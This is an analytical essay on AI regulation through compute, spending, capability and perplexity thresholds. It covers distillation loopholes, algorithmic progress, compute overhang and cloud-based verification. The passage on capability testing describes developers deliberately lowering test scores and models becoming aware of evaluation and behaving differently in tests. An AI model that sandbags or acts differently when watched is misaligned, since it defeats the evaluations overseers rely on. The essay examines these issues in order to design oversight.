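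Economists look for bunching by counting the firms at each size. They fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the line and compare it with the actual counts nearby. An excess just below the line and a shortage just above it suggest that firms are avoiding the duties. In France, many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, and far more firms have 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the burden of these laws was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

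The same test would be difficult to apply to AI. Fitting a smooth curve requires many firms near the line, and there are only dozens of frontier models. Outsiders' estimates of a model's compute are often too rough to tell whether it is above or below a line. A regulator that receives reports only from above the line would see the shortage above it but not the excess below.

For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues cite proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold too. This would also help detect "structuring", where a developer splits one large project into several small ones. Banks face the same problem with customers who divide a large cash deposit to avoid a reporting limit.

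How much bunching to expect below a threshold depends on the duties it triggers. At the illustrative rent used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million in chip rental alone. California's law mainly requires documents, and its legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Few of them would weaken a flagship model to avoid that paperwork. A licence that delayed a run by six months would give them a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold, so a threshold that works well for reporting may work badly for licensing.

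### What a count of pre-training misses

The earlier rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, is usually applied to pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Developers then improve the model in other ways, and the laws differ on which of these to count.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
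| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private training data, including data later discarded | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments that only teach the researchers something | Not counted | Not mentioned |
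| Running the finished model for users | Not counted | Not mentioned |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Both the EU and the American laws count compute used in this stage, so a model can cross the threshold long after pre-training. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and later adds 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the EU's threshold, but an outsider who estimated it from the parameters and pre-training tokens would place the model below. The Commission treats all these stages as part of a single model's lifecycle and expects developers to keep a running total, even after release.

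Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a task or style. It is harder to regulate when another company does it, because that company may use very little compute to change a very capable model. The Commission holds such a company responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which would be more than 10^25 FLOP for an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Most fine-tuning uses far less. California's definition of a frontier developer also depends on the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that adds a small amount to someone else's model is exempt.

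Small additions after the main training can raise a model's capability as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, according to estimates cited by Pistillo and colleagues. To catch every model that could be improved in this way to match an unimproved 10^26 model, a regulator would need to set the threshold between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a safety buffer of this kind, and a lower threshold for models that anyone can download, since others can train these further and nobody can recall them.

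Training compute does not include the compute used to run a model. A reasoning model that writes 100,000 tokens before answering uses roughly 100 times as much compute on the question as it would if it wrote 1,000. It may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, although its training compute is the same. Customers also combine models with search tools, memory and other software, or run many copies together. A figure fixed at the end of training cannot include this later compute, because it depends on what users do.

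### How distillation gets around the count

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute because the compute-intensive learning already took place in the teacher's training. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, though it does count the compute used to generate private training data.

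Suppose a student model with 100 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its teacher has a trillion active parameters, so generating each token takes about 2 trillion FLOP. If the teacher generates one trillion of the student's training tokens, that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total of 8 × 10^24 is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the teacher generates all 10 trillion, the total is 2.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The teacher's own training doesn't count in either case, even if it took 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

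The developer can change this result by publishing the teacher's outputs before using them. The Commission then no longer requires it to count the compute that generated them, and the second student also falls below the line. But publishing also gives the data to rivals, which makes this option less appealing. A company that buys the outputs from a rival may not know how large the teacher is, so it may have to guess at the compute.

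New York's legislature first tried to regulate distillation directly. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered models distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment dropped the provision on distilled models. A student model trained with 10^25 operations would therefore have been covered under the 2025 version if its compute cost exceeded $5 million, but is exempt under the amended act.

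Other methods work because the laws count compute separately for each model. A developer could train four models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and combine their answers. The Commission adds up the compute when a developer merges the parameters of several models into one, but these four would remain separate. The executive order's lower line for biology had a different gap, because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could have trained a general model on every known protein sequence and, by adding enough other data, been subject only to the higher line.

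### Is compute worth counting at all?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

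One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, soon outperformed. By the rule of thumb, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama took 7.2 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Hooker favours thresholds that change as the field does, along with an index that combines several measures of risk.

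In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments should then determine what the developer has to do. Pistillo and colleagues agree, noting that a developer can estimate compute before training and that others can check it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours that cloud companies already record for billing. A compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford runs of that size.

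This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold. If the first duty is only to notify the regulator, mistakenly including a model places little burden on its developer, who can then show that the model is weak. The reply works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter never selects them for closer inspection. The EU's power of designation helps only if the Commission learns about such a model some other way. Distilled models and specialised biology models are likely to need separate rules.

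The strength of Hooker's objection therefore depends on what happens when a developer crosses the line. A rough proxy is good enough for a duty to notify. If the line were a ban or a permanent cap, as some propose, each error would either stop a harmless project or permit a dangerous one, with no second stage to correct it. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute alone should not determine which safety measures a developer must take.

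A California law sets out useful criteria for comparing compute with the alternatives. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and favour ones that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first criterion fairly well. It has become less simple as training has become more complicated, and outsiders can verify it only if cloud companies cooperate or they have access to the developer's records.

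### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies rather than models. The rules would cover a company once, for example, its annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a set amount. They compare this with American financial regulation, where products change quickly but the firms that sell them are easy to identify. In 2025 they counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

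They give two reasons for preferring this trigger. Powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, so no single model's training compute describes them well. Some dangers, such as the theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an employee, also have little to do with a particular model. A company-wide rule can require a developer to protect itself against these no matter which model it is training.

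Spending on this scale is hard to disguise, and auditors already check company accounts. A developer could not avoid the threshold by dividing its work among four small models, since the spending on all four would count. It would have to reduce its total research budget, which is a much bigger sacrifice than making one training run a tenth smaller.

A developer has some room to lower its recorded spending. A cloud company that owns part of the developer could sell it chips at a discount, which would reduce the spending but not the compute. The developer could also move research into a joint venture or record it as a cost of serving customers. The law would need to value compute at market prices and include affiliates' spending, as California's revenue test includes their revenue.

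Revenue is a poorer substitute for spending. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the first version of New York's act defined a large developer by its compute costs, and that the amendment replaced this with revenue. A new company that had raised $5 billion from investors and spent it all on training, but had no product yet, would have counted as a large developer under the original test. Under the revenue test, it avoids the heavier duties until the year after its sales exceed $500 million, even though its model might be as dangerous as any on the market.

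A spending trigger can also miss dangerous models, because a small company might have distilled one or found a much cheaper training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not argue that company-based rules should replace all others.

### Testing capabilities directly

The most direct approach is to test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a secure network. Such a test applies as readily to a distilled model as to the model it was trained to imitate. It can also reflect the effects of reinforcement learning and extra computation during use, provided the testers give the model the same tools and time that a determined user would.

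A regulator cannot test a model before it exists, however, so a capability trigger comes too late to control the training run. Developers can forecast test results from smaller models, but Hooker's point about unpredictable abilities also applies to these forecasts. A test that finds no dangerous ability is also weak evidence of safety, because better prompting or a little more training may bring out one that the testers missed.

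Capability tests are also the easiest of these measures for a developer to influence. Companies usually want high scores, which help sell their products. If a high score brings regulation, they will want a low one, which is much easier to produce. The developer can use poor prompts, allow too little thinking time, or train the model to refuse the questions, all without removing the underlying ability. The model itself may also behave differently in a test. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects future models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated.

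Existing laws leave much of this control to developers. California requires each large developer to define its own capability thresholds and explain how it will assess them. In the EU, a developer that contests its classification submits its own benchmark results, or forecasts of them, as evidence that its model is not among the most advanced. Independent testers would reduce the problem if they had enough access to retrain the model and look for hidden abilities. Such testing takes time and skilled staff, which is another reason to use compute first to decide which models to test.

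### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI published Pachocki's proposal to measure how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model reads passages that were not in its training data and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score means better prediction.

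On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A later model scored about 0.76, which converts to 47%, and Pachocki reports that it began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

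Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none will go beyond until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Other limits would follow the first. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations and make the ability to monitor a model the main condition for going beyond the first limit. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

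Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when developers improve their training methods as well as when they use more chips. Developers can also forecast it fairly well from smaller runs. But it shares a weakness that Hooker found in compute, since Pachocki concedes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models were improving in many ways at once, so the mathematical results may not have come from better prediction.

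The bigger problem is that the score covers only pre-training. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that most of the large improvement between them came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below 0.90, they could have made much of that progress without breaking the agreement. A developer near a future limit could likewise stop pre-training early and put its compute into the later stages.

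Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one model's tokens average four bytes and it scores 0.8 per token, while another's average five bytes and it scores 1.0. Both score 0.2 per byte, so they predict the text equally well, even though the second looks worse per token. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested reporting scores per byte for this reason.

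A common test set is also necessary. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot normally see. A developer that chose its own test text could make its model look weaker under a limit by picking text that the model predicts badly. Microsoft has shown that direct comparison is possible by testing its MAI-2 base model, with OpenAI's permission, on the same data with the same tokens, and it reported a score of 0.819. A regulator could keep a secret test set and test every developer's model on it, though a developer that knew roughly what the set contained could still leave similar text out of its training data.

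A limit would also need frequent adjustment as scores approached their minimum. Some text is impossible to predict, so the minimum is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the error that better models could remove if the minimum were 0.60, but only a seventh if it were 0.20.

### Combining the triggers

Developers can influence all of these measures, so how a law combines them matters as much as which ones it uses. California imposes its heavier duties only on developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can avoid those duties by staying below either one. The EU's law applies if a model exceeds the compute threshold or if the Commission designates it for its capabilities or impact, so a developer has to avoid both to stay outside the law.

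If a regulator is worried about evasion, it is safer to join the criteria with "or" rather than "and". A law could require notification from any developer that exceeded a compute threshold or a spending threshold, and let the regulator order independent capability tests of other models that gave it cause for concern. A distilled model from a small company would still fall below both thresholds. But a large developer that shrank its training runs, split them up or moved its compute into later stages of training would remain covered because of its spending.

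## Revising the limit as algorithms improve

A limit in FLOP restricts how much arithmetic a developer does, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less arithmetic, so a fixed limit permits stronger models every year. Effective compute adjusts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date.

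Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in two years. About five weeks later, it will take less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### How fast the requirement falls

A common estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability threefold each year, but nobody knows the rate well. One way to estimate it is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure the trend. With few models, the result can be implausible. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that extending this single comparison over a year gives a gain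 of 5^12, or nearly 250 million. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies the method to many capability levels and combines the trends.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 AI models on one capability scale using 38 benchmarks. They then estimated how much extra compute contributes and attributed the rest of the frontier's rise to better software. The result depends heavily on which models they use to judge the effect of compute. They estimate that software improves about fourfold a year using Meta's Llama 2 models, but twentyfold using Llama 3.1.

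A third approach uses the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks prices for models that anyone can download and host, since competition should keep those prices close to cost, and then removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools one such estimate with three for training.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Range | Compute needed in two years for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today |
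|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, mainly for running models | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, a best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 10^24 |
| MIRI, median trend | 16-fold | Not given | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | Not given | 2.8 × 10^22 |

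These estimates measure somewhat different things. Catching up with an existing model is easier than building a better one, partly because a follower can train on the leader's outputs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute explains most of the performance of frontier models, whereas better methods matter much more for small, efficient ones. A regulator trying to stop a known capability from spreading should therefore use a catch-up rate, which is probably higher than the rate at the frontier.

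### Whether AI assistance has changed the rate

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR roughly estimated that the use of AI explains about 80% of it.

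METR did not publish a new rate of algorithmic progress, but an illustrative calculation shows how much the rate may have changed. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, the recent trend, and algorithms had been improving threefold a year, so effective compute was growing 15-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assume, doubling the pace of capability gains requires effective compute to grow 15 × 15, or 225-fold, a year. Training compute still grows only fivefold, so algorithms would have to improve 45-fold. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.3 instead, METR's lower figure, algorithms would have to improve about sevenfold.

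The 45-fold figure may well be too high. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the improvement could come from models reasoning for longer when people use them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures but not on a fourth. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show smaller gains than benchmarks do. AI assistance has probably sped up algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the amount is too uncertain to write into a law.

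The uncertainty matters even if the supply of chips stops growing. In Tadepalli's model, AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough and its efficiency at the tasks it already does grows faster than research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research effort by 0.86, both in logarithms, so the second condition barely holds. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Knowing the efficiency rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. That is a good reason to make developers report it.

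### Why one limit should fall and another rise

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford any given capability. The performance effect lets each developer, including the one with the largest budget, get more from the same budget.

For example, suppose a dangerous capability would take 10^27 FLOP with today's algorithms, and three developers can afford 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year and their budgets stay fixed, they reach the capability after about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 years. When the smallest developer gets there, the largest still has 100 times as much effective compute and may have found other dangers. If the largest also increases its compute fivefold a year, it reaches the capability in about ten months.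 Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually meet new dangers first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

Hardware also gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in AI chip performance per dollar about every two years. At the rent assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If algorithms improve threefold each year and chip performance per dollar doubles once in two years, reaching the same capability at the end of that period would cost about $8 million.

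The access effect is a reason to lower a cap. If the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach, the cap has to fall as fast as algorithms improve, from 10^26 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^25 in two years if algorithms improve threefold a year. As the cap falls, it restricts more harmless work, and a regulator has to watch many more computers. After six years the cap would be about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, within reach of many developers who are nowhere near the frontier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or start out broad.

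The performance effect is a reason to raise a reporting threshold meant to identify the few most capable models. As the largest developers use more compute, models trained with 10^26 FLOP become ordinary, and a fixed threshold requires reports on many models that are no longer among the most capable. If the frontier's compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold that keeps pace with it would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in two years, and would then be 225 times the cap.

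Raising the threshold is risky because a model that could help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of the largest developers to address the worst risks only "for a time". They suggest using that time to build defences with the strongest models, and acting early to stop the spread of capabilities that favour attackers, which may include some in biotechnology. A regulator could keep a low threshold for a short notification and raise only the threshold that triggers costly duties.

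### Whether a cap pushes effort into algorithms

A developer that can't use more compute has a stronger reason to look for better algorithms and data. If the cap applies only to the largest run, the developer can also use its spare chips for thousands of smaller experiments. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. So a cap might slow progress less than its designers expected.

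But algorithms and compute may not be substitutes in this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs grow: replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, and better balancing model size and data. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer in the paper's experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works like this, a cap on compute also slows the measured gains from algorithms.

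Large experiments also help researchers find out which ideas work. A literature review and small tests described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Chinese developers, who have had fewer advanced chips, are the closest thing to a real test of how a compute shortage affects algorithmic progress. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that their reputation for greater efficiency is exaggerated, since American companies have also been cutting the cost of a given capability about tenfold a year.

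The evidence slightly favours the view that a cap would slow algorithmic progress overall while shifting some effort into data and later stages of training, but it is thin. The transformer experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the 88% figure comes from extrapolating their results to runs 100,000 times larger. A cap on a developer's total compute would give the developer less room to redirect effort than a cap on its largest run.

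### What happens when a cap is lifted

Chips that accumulate under a cap create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use for training. Suppose a cap limits every training run to 10^26 FLOP for two years while developers keep buying chips at the old pace. When the cap ends, they can train with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a 25-fold jump. Lowering the cap to offset better algorithms holds capability steadier but makes the eventual jump larger. If the regulator had lowered the cap ninefold, the jump in compute from the last permitted model would be 225-fold.

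Second Thoughts describes a similar situation before ChatGPT, when the world already had huge chip factories, graphics chips built for games and vast amounts of digital text, so AI could grow very quickly once demand appeared. New algorithms could also contribute to a sudden jump. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. Developers could invent such a method under a cap without anyone knowing its full effect until the cap was gone.

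The jump may be smaller for several reasons. Developers who thought the cap would last would order fewer chips. The chips they did buy would be busy serving customers, whose demand in 2026 was strong enough to raise the rent on four-year-old H100s. Moving those chips to training would mean giving up revenue. Large runs also take months. None of this removes the overhang, because a company in a race may be willing to give up revenue for a lead.

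A regulator can avoid the jump by lifting the cap in steps. If the cap doubled every three months, closing a 25-fold gap would take about 14 months, and testers could examine the models at each level. Limiting chip production too, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would stop much of the stock from building up.

### When progress brings a tighter limit

A regulator that lowers the limit whenever it sees better algorithms gives developers a reason to hide them. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In planned economies, a factory that beat its target received a higher one the next year, so managers learned to hold output back.

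Suppose a developer finds a method that would earn it an extra $200 million this year. If it uses the method openly, the regulator will tighten the limit, which will cost the developer $150 million in each of the next two years. The developer would do better to shelve the method or use it only internally. If the limit instead depended on the average progress of five developers, one developer's discovery would tighten it about a fifth as much. The total cost would fall to around $60 million, and using the method openly would be profitable. Averaging works less well if the developers coordinate. A leading developer might even welcome a tighter limit that hurt rivals who lacked the method.

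Anthropic's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to see progress. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic, in a private version of its report, called it plausible that the true factor was higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

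The difference may have causes other than fear of regulation. Anthropic invited METR in, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drove the speed-up could help others go faster (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). But if a legal limit had been set to tighten once the speed-up reached a factor of two, the company would have had a further reason to report a figure just below that, such as 1.9. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls for developers to be required to report such figures. That requirement would need auditors with access like METR's.

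### Four ways to revise a limit

A good revision rule lets developers plan and keeps lobbyists from reopening it, but also responds when the facts change.

| Rule | Commitment | Flexibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic formula | Strong, since everyone knows how the limit will move | Depends on what the formula measures | A bad measure moves the limit wrongly |
| Scheduled review | Moderate, since the limit is fixed between reviews | Usually once a year or less | Developers can delay a release until after the review |
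| Regulator's discretion | Weak | Immediate | Invites lobbying and makes the ratchet effect worst |
| Adaptive speed limit | Strong in theory | Responds to new information | Needs a reliable measure of the technology's level |

A simple formula would be:

next year's cap = this year's cap × permitted growth in effective compute / growth in efficiency

If the law lets effective compute double each year and algorithms are expected to improve threefold in the next year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP falls to 6.7 × 10^25. If algorithms actually improve tenfold, the lowered cap lets effective compute grow 6.7-fold instead of doubling.

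Better measurement would help. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best scores that models reach with a given amount of pre-training, and can nearly reproduce the full result with about 20% of the testing. But a formula that reacts quickly will also react to noise. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed. On real data it found a 1.95-fold acceleration in 2024, just short of the twofold trigger. Such an alarm is better used to call an early review than to change the limit automatically.

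Scheduled reviews, like the annual one that California will begin in 2027, leave time to weigh conflicting evidence, but the cap effectively loosens between reviews as algorithms improve. After a year, it permits three times the intended effective compute if algorithms have improved threefold, and 45 times at the extreme rate calculated above. A law could reduce this effect by making the cap fall at a preset rate unless the review finds a reason to change it. The preset rate doesn't depend on what developers reveal, so it also gives them no reason to hide progress between reviews.

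*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that learns about its technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either bears less of the harm than society does or gains more from success. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows by then, and forbids the company to go further. Below that limit, the company can scale up freely and pays nothing.

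They prove that no other rule guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows. The rule stops a company that wants to go too fast. A company that chooses to go slower, despite being keener on the technology than society is, probably has a good reason to wait, and society benefits from its caution. The result still holds if waiting also gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger.

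Among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator will never have reason to abandon, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to rewrite a rule can influence the next version by stopping early or continuing. A regulator that reconsiders the speed limit will choose the same rule again, so its commitment is credible even though the limit itself moves.

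Two assumptions make regulation easier in the model than in practice. The model has only one company, so no rival can push that company to go faster than its own information would justify. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced, whereas real developers can hide better algorithms. A speed limit in raw FLOP would not restrict progress from hidden algorithms, so the regulator would have to set the limit in effective compute, using efficiency data that auditors had checked inside the companies.

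## Getting reliable information about who is training what

Every control described so far depends on facts that a regulator can't observe directly, such as the size of a training run. The people who know these facts usually gain or lose something by disclosing them, so each source of information can be distorted in its own way.

| Source | What it can show | Who controls it | Why they might shade the truth |
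|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | Size, purpose and timing of a run | The developer | To avoid duties and protect secrets |
| Cloud provider's records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | The provider | To keep a customer or protect an affiliate |
| Chip register | Who owns the chips, and where they are | Chip makers, sellers and owners | To protect sales or conceal purchases |
| Functions built into chips | Location, and perhaps what the chip computed | The chip maker, then the owner | To avoid cost and oversight |
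| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are, and how busy | Governments, researchers and power companies | Usually little reason |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, and how a developer divides its compute | The evaluators, on terms the developer often sets | To keep their access |
| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Individual employees | Fear of retaliation, or hope of a reward |

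Developers' own reports are the natural starting point, because only the developer knows what it plans to do next. But a regulator needs some way to check them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that the American executive order of 2023 made developers report their training compute, security measures and test results, but didn't specify how anyone would verify the reports. The other sources are useful mainly for checking what developers report.

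### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers. Heim and colleagues propose that these providers, like banks guarding against money laundering, confirm who their customers are, keep records, check customers' claims, and cut off access when the law requires it. Few customers can afford a frontier training run, so a provider could thoroughly investigate each one that can, including who ultimately owns it.

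A cloud provider can use its existing billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done, without looking at the customer's code or data. For example, if a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, those chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so the customer can't have completed a 10^26-FLOP run on them. Counters on the chips can give a closer estimate.

It is harder to tell whether the customer was training one large model, training several small ones, or doing something else. Heim and colleagues list some signs of a large training run: tens of thousands of chips working together, a steady load, regular patterns of traffic between chips, and little contact with the internet. Classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But commercial data centres are more varied than that cluster.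 Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm could lead to a report to the government.

Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs a year, 50 of which are frontier training runs, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind. It will flag about 48 of the frontier runs and about 500 other jobs, so more than 90% of its flags will be wrong. If the provider first sets aside every job too small to be a frontier run and 200 remain, the classifier will still flag about 48 frontier runs but only seven or eight other jobs. Heim and colleagues also propose that customers declare what they are doing, so that staff can follow up when the declaration and the classifier disagree.

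None of this shows which data a developer used or whether it ran a required safety test. To check either, a provider would need access to the customer's code and data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. "Confidential computing" may eventually help by using security features in the chip to certify a particular fact about a job while hiding everything else from the provider.

The arrangement also relies on the provider's willingness to report its own customers. A frontier developer may be one of the provider's largest sources of revenue. The two may also belong to the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as Microsoft has had with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, because both sides profit from rapid progress. They suggest more outside scrutiny, rules to keep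 providers independent of their customers, and perhaps licences that a provider could lose. Their reporting rules would also cover a company's use of its own data centres, so that it couldn't avoid reporting by claiming to have no customer.

### American rules on rented chips

The United States is starting to require such checks, though to enforce its export controls rather than to monitor training. Chinese companies that can't buy the most advanced American chips have been renting them in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on this remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or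 certain other countries. The supplier is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before the sale.

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the rule's limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier. It requires information about who owns those customers but not about what they train.

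The rule's legal position is uncertain. It takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it, which had not happened as of late November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it as of November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

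### Registers of chips and data centres

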